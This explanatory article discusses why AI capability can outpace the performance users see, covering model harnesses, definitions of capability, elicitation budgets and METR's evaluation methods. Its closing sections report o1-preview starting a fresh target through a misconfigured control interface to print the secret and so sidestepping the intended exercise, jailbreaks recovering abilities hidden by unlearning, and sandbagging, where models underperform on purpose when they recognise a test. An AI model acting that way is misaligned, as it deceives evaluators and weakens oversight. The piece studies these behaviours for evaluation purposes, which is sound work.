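# When AI Capability Grows Faster Than the Performance Users See

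## From a trained model to the product people use

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce its own text, including computer code and mathematics. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let people use such a model through a chat window or within other software. The model's capability is distinct from how well the product works for its users, and in November 2026 the gap between the two looked very large.

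On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function used to estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate proof checkers had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files also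 compiled on servers at the University of Waterloo, and that the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. As recently as 12 August, Howlett had written in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem.

Most people use these models for more ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion ChatGPT users and lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* includes emails, translation and document summaries among the common writing requests. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. According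 to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 42% of adults use them to search for information, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. These figures probably miss some of the more demanding work. For instance, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and the coding product Codex, so OpenAI warns that it likely underrepresents business and technical use.

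Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and summaries may well have noticed no change between August and November. If the performance users see improves slowly, has the model's ability improved slowly too?

The proof leaves two possibilities open. Williams raises the first, that the kind of intelligence behind it may not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, slow progress on everyday tasks accurately reflects the model's everyday ability. The second is that the model has the ability, but something between it and the user holds it back. Telling which is true in a given case requires knowing what lies between the model and the user.

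### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a small company's invoicing program prints the wrong due date for some customers. The fault is in a helper file that converts time zones. An employee opens an AI product, pastes in the code that prints the invoice, and types, "Due dates are sometimes a day early. Fix this." At least seven layers affect whether the employee gets a working fix.

Initial training, or pre-training, happens months earlier. Software cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts each next token better. For a text made of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, training lowers the quantity

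$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. To predict a great deal of text about calendars, time zones and date-handling code, the model has to pick up much of what a programmer would need to know for the invoice bug. But at this stage it only continues text. It might follow the employee's message with a second complaint from another annoyed user, because that is how threads on help forums often go.

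Post-training is everything the developer does to the parameters after that. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer requests rather than just continue their text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person, another model, or an automatic test scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method suits bug fixing well because a computer can run the repaired program and check whether it works. After post-training, the parameters usually stay fixed until the next release, so every later layer has to use them as they are.

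The company behind the product puts a system prompt before the employee's message. This is a set of standing instructions that users generally do not see. An instruction to keep answers short does no harm to a recipe, but it may lead the model to answer a question about the invoice bug with a one-line guess. Two products that use the same model can differ noticeably because of their system prompts alone.

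Then there is the matter of getting anything done. A language model outputs tokens and nothing else. To open a file or run a test, it needs software that reads some of those tokens as a command, carries the command out and returns the result as new text. This software is the scaffold, or harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an AI agent as a pair,

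$$\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle,$$

with $\mathcal{M}$ for the model and $\mathcal{H}$ for the harness, and they divide the harness into six parts. In the invoice case, an observation interface would show the model the project's files and error messages. A context manager would choose which of these to fit into the model's limited input, and a control loop would decide whether the model gets another turn. An action interface would let it edit and run code, a store would keep the state of the work from one turn to the next, and a verification and governance layer would run the tests and block forbidden actions.

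The same survey defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal in a closed loop of perceiving its surroundings, tracking the state of the task, deciding, acting and adapting to feedback. A model that replies once in a chat window is not an agent in this sense. It receives only the code that the employee pasted, not the time-zone helper file, so it will probably suggest a plausible fix in the wrong place. An agent with the same parameters could search the project, find the helper file, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail.

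How long a model can keep trying depends on inference compute, the computation it uses while working on a task. People often count this in tokens, because each token requires another round of calculation. A product can let the model write out long reasoning before it answers, make several attempts and keep the best, or run many copies at once, all of which cost money. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the Riemann proof cost. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a personal blog post, points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of the company's computing he used. The claim in the title is the blogger's opinion, but the length of the proof gives it some support. At ten tokens a line, probably a low guess, the proof's 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens, not counting abandoned attempts.

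The seller's product limits determine which model a subscription includes, how many messages it allows, how long a task may run, whether the model can execute code, and which requests the product refuses. The employee with the invoice bug may be on a free plan with a smaller model, or the session may end before the tests finish. Sellers choose these limits for reasons of cost, speed and safety, and can change them overnight.

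The last factor is the user's skill. An employee who adds that only customers abroad have complained has already done much of the diagnosis. Skill also matters in judging the answer, since a person who cannot read code may throw away a correct fix or keep a wrong one. Only about one in five US adults told Gottfried and colleagues they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot.

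Alpöge is at the other end of that scale. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. At his direction, he and Claude combined two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right analogous situation. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

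This makes it hard to say what changed after August, when Claude could not do it. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Organizational AI Gap* that Alpöge was working with Anthropic's newest model, so training may have improved. But there was also a new mathematical result to build on, an expert who saw where to take it, and an unknown amount of computing. Any of these, or all of them together, could have made the difference.

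### What a score and an impression measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks that Guo and colleagues discuss, is close to the invoice example. It uses real problem reports from open-source software projects, requires a change to the code, and runs the project's tests on the result. Whoever runs it must first choose a prompt, a scaffold, a limit on tokens and a number of attempts, so the score depends on both the model and those choices. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's quality depends on how the model, the software that runs it, the structure of the task and the design of the evaluation interact.

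A user's impression is also a measurement, but a less systematic one. It is based on the few tasks the user happened to try at the product's default settings, and it depends on the user's skill at both prompting and judging the answers.

Some invented numbers show what can happen when several layers lie between the model and the result. Say that a fix for a bug like the invoice one requires three things: the product supplies the right file (probability $f$), the model writes a correct repair once it has the file (probability $m$), and the user recognises the repair and applies it properly (probability $u$). If these are independent, the chance of success is

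$$P = f \times m \times u.$$

If $f = 0.3$, $m = 0.5$ and $u = 0.8$, the success rate is 12%. A much better model raises $m$ to 0.9, but the success rate rises only to about 22%, and a user who tries four or five such bugs a month could easily miss the difference. Later, the seller lets the model search the whole project, which raises $f$ to 0.9 and the success rate to about 65%. To the user this looks like a sudden leap in AI, although the model has not changed. If $f had been zero, no improvement in the model would have raised the success rate.

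Real layers are not independent. A better model might detect that a file is missing and request it, which would also raise $f$ and let the user see the improvement sooner. How tightly the layers depend on one another has to be determined case by case. Still, the multiplication shows that a flat result is weak evidence about any single layer.

Benchmark scores can stay flat for similar reasons. If the token limit cuts most attempts short, a model that could use more time gains little from its extra ability. If earlier models already solved nearly all the tasks, a better model has almost no room to raise the score. Guo and colleagues describe several older question-and-answer benchmarks as close to that point for the leading models. Sometimes a score stays flat because the model didn't improve. A score can also rise without any change to the model, for example because of a better scaffold.

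One way to tell these cases apart is to change a layer and run the task again. Researchers call any effort to get a model to show an ability "elicitation", whether by rewording the prompt, adding tools, allowing more computation or fine-tuning the model (a further round of training, usually on a small set of examples). Rewording is the easiest of these, but Guo and colleagues note that while prompting can bring out a model's existing abilities, it cannot by itself supply missing knowledge.

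Help can also replace the model's own work. If the employee hands over the time-zone file and the model repairs it, the repair is the model's, but if the employee explains which line is wrong and what should replace it, the model has done little more than type. An exact definition of capability has to separate helping the model from doing the job for it, but the example already shows why any claim about what a model "can do" should include the amount of help allowed. Capability stock therefore means what a model can be brought to do with a stated amount of effort, tools and computation. Its counterpart, realised performance, is how well the model does in the products, settings and tasks in which people use it.

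### Who needs the answer

Safety evaluators, who test whether a model could help with something dangerous, care mostly about capability stock. An average user's experience is of little use to them, because the person they worry about is skilled, patient and willing to pay for computing. That person may also bypass the product's limits, for instance by running a model whose parameters are public. Underestimating an ability is usually a worse mistake for evaluators than overestimating it, and one reliable way to elicit the ability matters more than many failed prompts.

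Forecasters need to track capability stock, realised performance and the delay between them. The Riemann proof surprised most of them. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem (a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis) would be solved by the end of 2026. The forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035. Mowshowitz thinks that figure is slightly unfair to the forecasters, many of whom do not keep their numbers up to date, but does not believe they really expected a date anywhere near 2026. When an ordinary accountant will get comparable help needs a separate forecast, because it depends on prices, product decisions and habits as well as on models.

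A company that buys AI wants to know what it will get with its own staff, files and budget. If the results disappoint, it has to decide whether to wait for a better model or fix its own set-up. Mollick reports that executives tell him almost every company has a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while the rest of the organisation struggles to benefit. These are anecdotes, and the multiples are rough. If they are even partly right, the model cannot be what is holding back other teams doing comparable work. The company then has a capability overhang, which is a gap between what available AI systems can do and the value that people and organisations get from them.

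When policymakers decide which models a company may release, they need to know what determined users could get a model to do. For policy on jobs or schools, they need to know what people are doing with AI this year, which may be a good deal less. Timing complicates both decisions. A regulator who tests a model in March tests it with the scaffolds and computing budgets available then, and by September the model may be able to do more, even with the same parameters.

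## What it means for a model to have a capability

If a model does more in September than it did in March with the same parameters, it may have gained a capability over the summer, or it may have had the capability all along without anyone eliciting it. Choosing between these descriptions requires a definition of capability.

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. A tired person who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. A machine may fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because a superficial constraint keeps it from showing that knowledge, so a fair comparison puts people and machines under equivalent constraints.

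Ignoring this can reverse a result. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, recount a dispute over sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a subject many words back. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the hard cases better than language models. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

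Performance can also overstate competence, as when a student cheats on an exam. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Their definition leaves open which conditions are ideal for a language model and what would count as cheating by one.

### When a model counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin with the definition they think most machine-learning researchers already use: a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. This handles unfair failures well enough, because a model that fails on one bad prompt may still succeed reliably under other conditions. But it also counts coincidental successes as capabilities. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of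 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition. Real benchmarks have the same problem. McCoy and colleagues showed that BERT, an early language model, did well on a standard test of logical inference largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its score fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

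To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin borrow from an old philosophical account of human ability, on which a person can do something when they would do it if they tried. In their version, a model can do X when, under some set of background conditions and reliably across many questions, its output succeeds at X if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. They call being directed at a task "trying" for convenience, and the account doesn't require the model to have intentions.

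They then turn "trying" into a two-part test. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters for the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when "the sum of" replaces "plus". The model told to say 57 fails the first part, and a model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A model that answers 58 in every wording, and 59 once 23 becomes 24, passes both parts but gets the sum wrong, so it counts as trying and failing.

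An evaluator who follows this account runs many questions under several set-ups, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, and measures how often the rest succeed. A refusal is therefore not evidence for or against ability. According to Harding and Sharadin, training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, while its success rate when it does try stays about the same. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls a systematic tendency of this kind a "propensity" and distinguishes it from a capability.

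Harding and Sharadin admit that the test has limits. The second half of the test is hard to run for translation, because almost any change to a sentence matters for translating it. If only a handful of outputs pass, the evidence is weak. A model would also count as able if it would succeed when it tried, even if no prompt could get it to try. They offer an amendment requiring that the attempt be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of making one.

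Whether a model has a capability then depends on what counts as part of the model and what counts as its conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and gives a score to each possible next token. The rest belongs to the conditions: the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, the prompt, any content filter, and any program that runs the model's code. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adds the token or query limit and, where relevant, the hardware. The boundary is partly a convention. If evaluators hold a feature fixed in every test, they may as well treat it as part of the model, and Harding and Sharadin would count a sufficiently complex scaffold as a new model.

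### Three hidden causes of failure

Nobody can test a model under every set of background conditions, so it helps to know what tends to cause failures. Millière and Rathkopf describe three causes that can hide a competence.

The first is an extra demand in the task. To test whether models track grammar, Hu and Frank asked them which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to answer 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produced better results, because explicitly judging a sentence is a separate skill from following the grammar.

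A limit on computation can have the same effect. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that reworks its internal state for as many rounds as the tester allows before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because the "blank" were too big. The model favours "jars" after a few rounds, but with the same parameters and more rounds it favours "glow sticks", the correct answer.

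Mechanisms inside the model can also interfere with one another. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock face. The networks formed a general method for adding, but answers memorised earlier in training still affected the output, and scores on new sums stayed low until further training removed the memorised answers. This case is more awkward than the others because the further training changed the parameters, and so produced a different model on Harding and Sharadin's account.

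Repeating a test with the same bad set-up will not average such failures out. It will only give a more precise estimate of the model's score under that set-up. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that the usual statistics treat errors as random noise around a true score, whereas a language model's score shifts systematically with the wording, the settings and the surrounding context.

### Stock, budget and realised performance

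"Some set of conditions" is too generous for practical purposes, because it puts no limit on what the conditions may cost. Adding a limit gives the capability stock. For a model $m$, a set of tasks $T$ and an elicitation budget $b$,

$$S(m,T,b)=\max_{e\,:\,c(e)\le b}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[p(m,e,t)\big].$$

Here $e$ is one complete way of eliciting the ability, including prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computation; $c(e)$ is its cost; and $p(m,e,t)$ is the chance that model $m$ succeeds at task $t$ when elicited that way. $S$ is the best average success rate that anyone could get from the model at a cost of at most $b$.

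The budget covers money, staff time, training data and computation per task, and it must include the work that a competent team would expect to spend finding the set-up. The evaluator must fix the set-up before drawing the tasks to be scored, so that it cannot contain their answers. This excludes the employee who tells the model which line of the invoicing program is wrong and what to put there. The resources a set-up requires must also be assessed at a stated date, because they can change. If a scaffold takes a team six months to build in March but is a free download by September, $S$ at the same budget has risen. If the evaluator instead missed a set-up that was already within budget in March, the March estimate was too low and $S$ itself has not changed.

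Realised performance is an average over what people do:

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(m,u_i,t_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the task on the $i$-th occasion of use and $u_i$ is the set-up on that occasion, with the product's limits and the user's skill included. If $T$ has the same mix of tasks as actual use, no user spends more than $b$, and no user does the model's work for it, then $R$ cannot exceed $S$. With a different mix it can. People who mostly ask for recipes may well see a higher success rate than an evaluator who sets olympiad problems.

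*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published definition to $S$. It calls a model $(b,\delta)$-adaptable to a task if a program of at most $b$ bits, with access to the model's parameters, can reach a score of $\delta$. This is the same as $S(m,T,b)\ge\delta$ when $b$ is measured in bits. The paper measures how the score rises with $b$ for models that had only been pre-trained. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with an empty prompt. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little.

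A question like "how good is this model at school mathematics?" has no single answer, and a very small intervention can account for most of the difference between the possible answers. But program length in bits doesn't fully measure the resources an intervention requires. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the work of finding it, and a short program can also take a very long time to run.

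An example with invented numbers shows how $S$ and $R$ can differ. Let $T$ be bugs like the one in the invoicing program, in the same mix that users bring, and let $b$ be $5 of computation per bug plus two weeks of an engineer's time for setup. A seller replaces its old model with a new one, and months later adds a scaffold that lets the model search the whole project.

| | $S$ at budget $b$ | $R$ | Difference |
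|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old product | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| New model, old product | 70% | 34% | 36 points |
| New model, new scaffold | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The new model raises the stock, $S$, by 30 points, but users see only 4 of them because the product still gives the model only the code they paste in. The scaffold then raises $R$, the performance users see, by another 26 points. $S$ stays the same, because an engineer could already have built a similar scaffold in two weeks. The same scaffold could not have raised $R$ above 40% with the old model.

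An evaluator who hadn't thought of searching the whole project might have estimated the new model's $S$ at 50%, and would have had to revise that figure when the scaffold came out. Published figures for a capability stock are lower-bound estimates, so they can jump even when the stock hasn't changed.

### Three hard cases

**Fine-tuning that teaches.** A little extra training may bring out a skill or put one in. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that the two cases can start from identical scores, and that both can improve with more data. They propose to measure how much the model had to absorb on the way:

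$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i-L\big).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss, in bits, on the $i$-th training answer just before it trains on that answer, and $L$ is its average loss on new examples after training. Suppose two models train on 100 yes-or-no questions, and both start at 1 bit per question, which is the loss from guessing, and finish at 0.1 bits. If the first drops to 0.1 after five questions, its total is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. If the second needs sixty questions, its total is 54 bits. Comparing scores before and after training would show no difference between them.

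A few bits can be enough because the model may only need to know which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of reply the task calls for, but it would hardly teach arithmetic to a model that had none. *Bits That Count* reports that, in tests of the measure on several model families, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

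$S$ includes both kinds of training, up to the budget. For a safety evaluator that is mostly right, since a harmful skill that someone can install for $200 is about as worrying as one they can uncover for $200. But a large enough $b$ would pay for training a new model from scratch, and then $S$ would depend almost entirely on the budget rather than on $m$. The amount allowed for training therefore has to be small relative to the cost of the original training. Harding and Sharadin reach a similar position with a different argument. They hold that fine-tuning strictly creates a new model, but that if it took very little computation, this is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability.

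Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles in which one string of letters changes into another and the solver has to change a third string in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, which language models did badly without a tool for running code, such as a Python interpreter.

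Giving a model a counting tool seems fair in a test of analogy, but in a test of counting the tool does the very task being tested. One way to check whether a score comes mostly from the tool is to put a much weaker model into the same set-up and see if the score barely drops. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a choice between studying the bare model and studying the whole system, and compares it with a philosophical view that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. A company buying software has little reason to care whether the model or the tool produces the result. A researcher comparing two models does, and should give both the same tools or report the tools with the score.

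Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it will produce any text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 20-token answer would take about $10^{94}$ attempts on average, so no feasible number of attempts gives UNIFORM a meaningful $S$.

A less extreme case is a weak model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts. It will succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 95% of the time (evaluators call this kind of figure pass@k). Whether that counts as a capability depends on what it takes to find a correct answer. If the task is a proof in Lean, a computer can check all 300 attempts with little compute, and the 95% belongs in $S$ if $b$ covers the attempts. If a lawyer has to read 300 draft contracts, the lawyer's hours count towards the budget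 and will probably exhaust it.

### Can anyone refute a claim about latent ability?

A sceptic can object that "latent capability" explains too much, because any failure can be blamed on the prompt, the scaffold or a lack of computation. That explanation is sometimes right. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes numerous cases in which people have drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Still, one success can prove that a model succeeds in some set-up, while no number of failures can disprove it. Harding and Sharadin's definition has the same problem. Their procedure concludes that a model lacks an ability when no set of conditions works, but an evaluator only tries a few.

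The best way to make a capability claim testable is to fix the budget. "This model could do an accountant's work" is almost impossible to test. A more testable claim is "With a spreadsheet program, $50 of computation per task and two weeks of one engineer's time, this model will complete 70% of these month-end accounts to the firm's own standard." An evaluator can give that budget to each of several competent teams. If the best team reaches only 20%, that is strong evidence against the claim. Its defender can't rescue it by arguing that the model would have done better with a million dollars, because that is a different claim, with a different budget $b$.

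This does not fully answer the objection, because $S$ is a maximum over every set-up within the budget, including those that none of the teams thought of. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that their version of the quantity is uncomputable, so although each program they find shows what is achievable, a shorter one may always exist. Failed attempts are therefore evidence against a high value of $S$, but they don't rule it out. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the teams were and how widely they searched. Most empirical claims have the same limitation, and setting a budget is still a large improvement on having none.

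### Where the comparison with a stock fails

Capability is like a stock of goods in that it can build up for some time before anyone uses it, but use does not deplete it. After a model has repaired a million people's invoicing programs, it is as capable as before. Computation does run short, because a chip serving one user is unavailable to another, and computation belongs to $b$.

The stock also has no natural unit. Economists can add up factories and lorries, at least roughly, by their price. Success rates on different tasks have no such common measure, so 70% on bug repairs and 40% on contracts can't be meaningfully added. The theory behind many school and university tests offers one remedy. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $d$. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(\theta-d)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from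 0 to 1. This puts different questions on one scale, but the scale has no fixed zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.

The choice of theory also matters. Jo and Wilson point out that under some versions of this approach, two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions each got wrong. Even a plain percentage needs careful interpretation, because how much it changes depends on how task difficulty is distributed. If most of the tasks in $T$ are about equally hard, a slight improvement in the model can carry it past nearly all of them at once, raising $S$ from 40% to 70%. The same improvement might add two or three points if the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

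## Why a failed test does not show that an ability is absent

How much a failed test should change an evaluator's mind about an ability depends on how often the test would work on a model that does have it. Call that rate $r$, and let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model is able. If a model without the ability never passes, then after a failure

$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}.$$

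Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. If the test brings out the ability nine times in ten when the model has it, a failure lowers that chance to 9%. If the test works only one time in five, a failure lowers it only to 44%. In both cases, a pass shows that the model has the ability. Evaluators rarely know $r$, the probability that a test brings out an ability the model has, so they try to raise it with better elicitation and estimate it with experiments.

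A pass shows that a model has an ability only if the model used that ability to pass. In the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for its reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which a bug prevented the target computer from starting. A version of o1-preview found a control interface that a configuration error had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret text. That took some skill, but the model never exploited the flaw that the exercise was about. Lucky guesses and memorised answers cause the same problem more often. Even a valid pass shows only that the model can do the task, so evaluators need repeated runs to find out how reliably it does so.

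### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and its score after better elicitation on the same tasks. If $e_0$ is the original set-up and $e_1$ the better one,

$$G=\text{score}(m,T,e_1)-\text{score}(m,T,e_0).$$

A small $G$ may mean that the original test was good, or that the second attempt was not much better. What lies beyond $e_1$ remains unknown.

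The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers the usual prompts, tools and scaffolds, and set-ups in which several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute's checklist also requires a proper baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers record the attempts that didn't work. Without that record, a reader cannot tell how many attempts came before a low score.

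Some evaluators also describe an "evals gap", a shortage of good tests for the decisions that depend on them. Better elicitation does not help detect a risk that no test covers.

### Sorting the failures

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reads through failed runs to estimate how much more a model could do. Under its procedure, evaluators first make sure that the model follows instructions and uses tools, give it the best scaffold available, and keep whichever version scores highest. They then run it on development tasks, look for the main causes of failure, and fix what they can. They save a separate set of test tasks for last so that nobody can fit the fixes to them.

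How evaluators handle a failure on a test task depends on its cause. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and one fix will work for almost any task. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o padded a tool command with so much blank space that the command broke, which simple error handling in the scaffold could prevent. Evaluators may repair a failure like this and continue the run, or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix, so evaluators count it as a failure. A trade-off has an easy fix that might do harm on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere. Evaluators can patch a trade-off during the test, or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept the failures that remain.

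Afterwards, the evaluators check whether their result is too low or too high. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, while passes on very hard ones may be luck. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the fixes were too specific. The evaluators also try the whole procedure on a familiar model, and they state that they know of no easy way to improve the result much. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve it. METR offered all this as informed guesswork and had not yet tested whether failures fall naturally into the three classes.

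METR applied the classes to 152 failed runs of an agent built on GPT-4o. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each run, and METR judged 78 of these mistakes (51%) spurious, 68 (45%) real and 6 (4%) trade-offs. Bad reasoning accounted for 28% of the mistakes. In another 12%, the agent submitted an answer before it had enough information, even though it had plenty of tokens left.

If a failure is spurious, a fix should work. METR tested this on a small scale, using ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. Staff rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions and continued with the first one that did not have the fault. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model, recognised this kind of mistake in all 20 cases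 that METR gave it, so the fix did not require someone who knew the answer.

Only four of the ten resampled runs succeeded, which is a reason to interpret the 51% cautiously. Suppose an agent passes 40% of its runs and 51% of its failures are spurious. If every spurious failure became a pass, the pass rate would be 71%. If only four in ten did, it would be 52%. Four successes in ten runs are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and METR chose the runs from tasks where it expected spurious failures. Resampling also gives the agent another chance to succeed by luck, and METR reports no comparison with runs that resumed from the same point without other changes.

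### Two attempts to find an upper limit

METR had little time to test o1-preview. According to OpenAI, METR received an early version of the model on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. With a basic scaffold, both models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview scored below models that were already public. Yet the o1 models seemed better than the public models at writing code in one step, making plans and suggesting corrections. METR therefore adapted the scaffold so that the o1 models advised other models. The resulting agents did about as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

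The changes aimed at o1-preview had smaller, mixed effects on other models, so the original scaffold, though the same for every model, had not suited them all equally well. METR found that it "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities" of the o1 models, because a little work on the scaffold had raised scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

By late 2025, METR was also relying on developers to tell it what it might have missed. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, OpenAI assured it that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these statements. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which appeared to perform worse than METR's own.

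METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. When METR removed seven tasks it judged faulty, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure is highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. Such corrections nearly always raise a score. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5 also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

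### Refusals, removal and deliberate underperformance

Safety training can lower a score even when the test works as intended. A model that refuses a request gets the same zero from an automatic scorer as one that tries and fails. Developers can avoid this by testing a version without the safety training. For the full o1 model, one chart in OpenAI's system card shows the higher of the pass rates with and without safety training.

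Two versions of a model may differ in more than their willingness to answer. A near-final o1-preview with safety training solved 26.7% of a set of high-school hacking exercises within 12 attempts. The final version, which also had safety training, solved 43.0%, about the same as the version without it. Someone who compared only the near-final version with the one without safety training could have blamed the training for a gap that disappeared in the final version.

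Developers also try to remove dangerous abilities, for instance through "unlearning", or further training meant to erase particular knowledge. If this works, the model fails a test because it no longer has the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points to growing evidence that many such techniques only hide abilities, which people can often recover with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). If fine-tuning restores the ability instead, it may have retaught the knowledge rather than uncovered it.

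A model might also do worse because it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) argues that leading models already have many of the abilities sandbagging would require, such as detecting some evaluations and imitating a less capable system. A developer could also train a model to fail, or careless unlearning could produce the same behaviour by accident.

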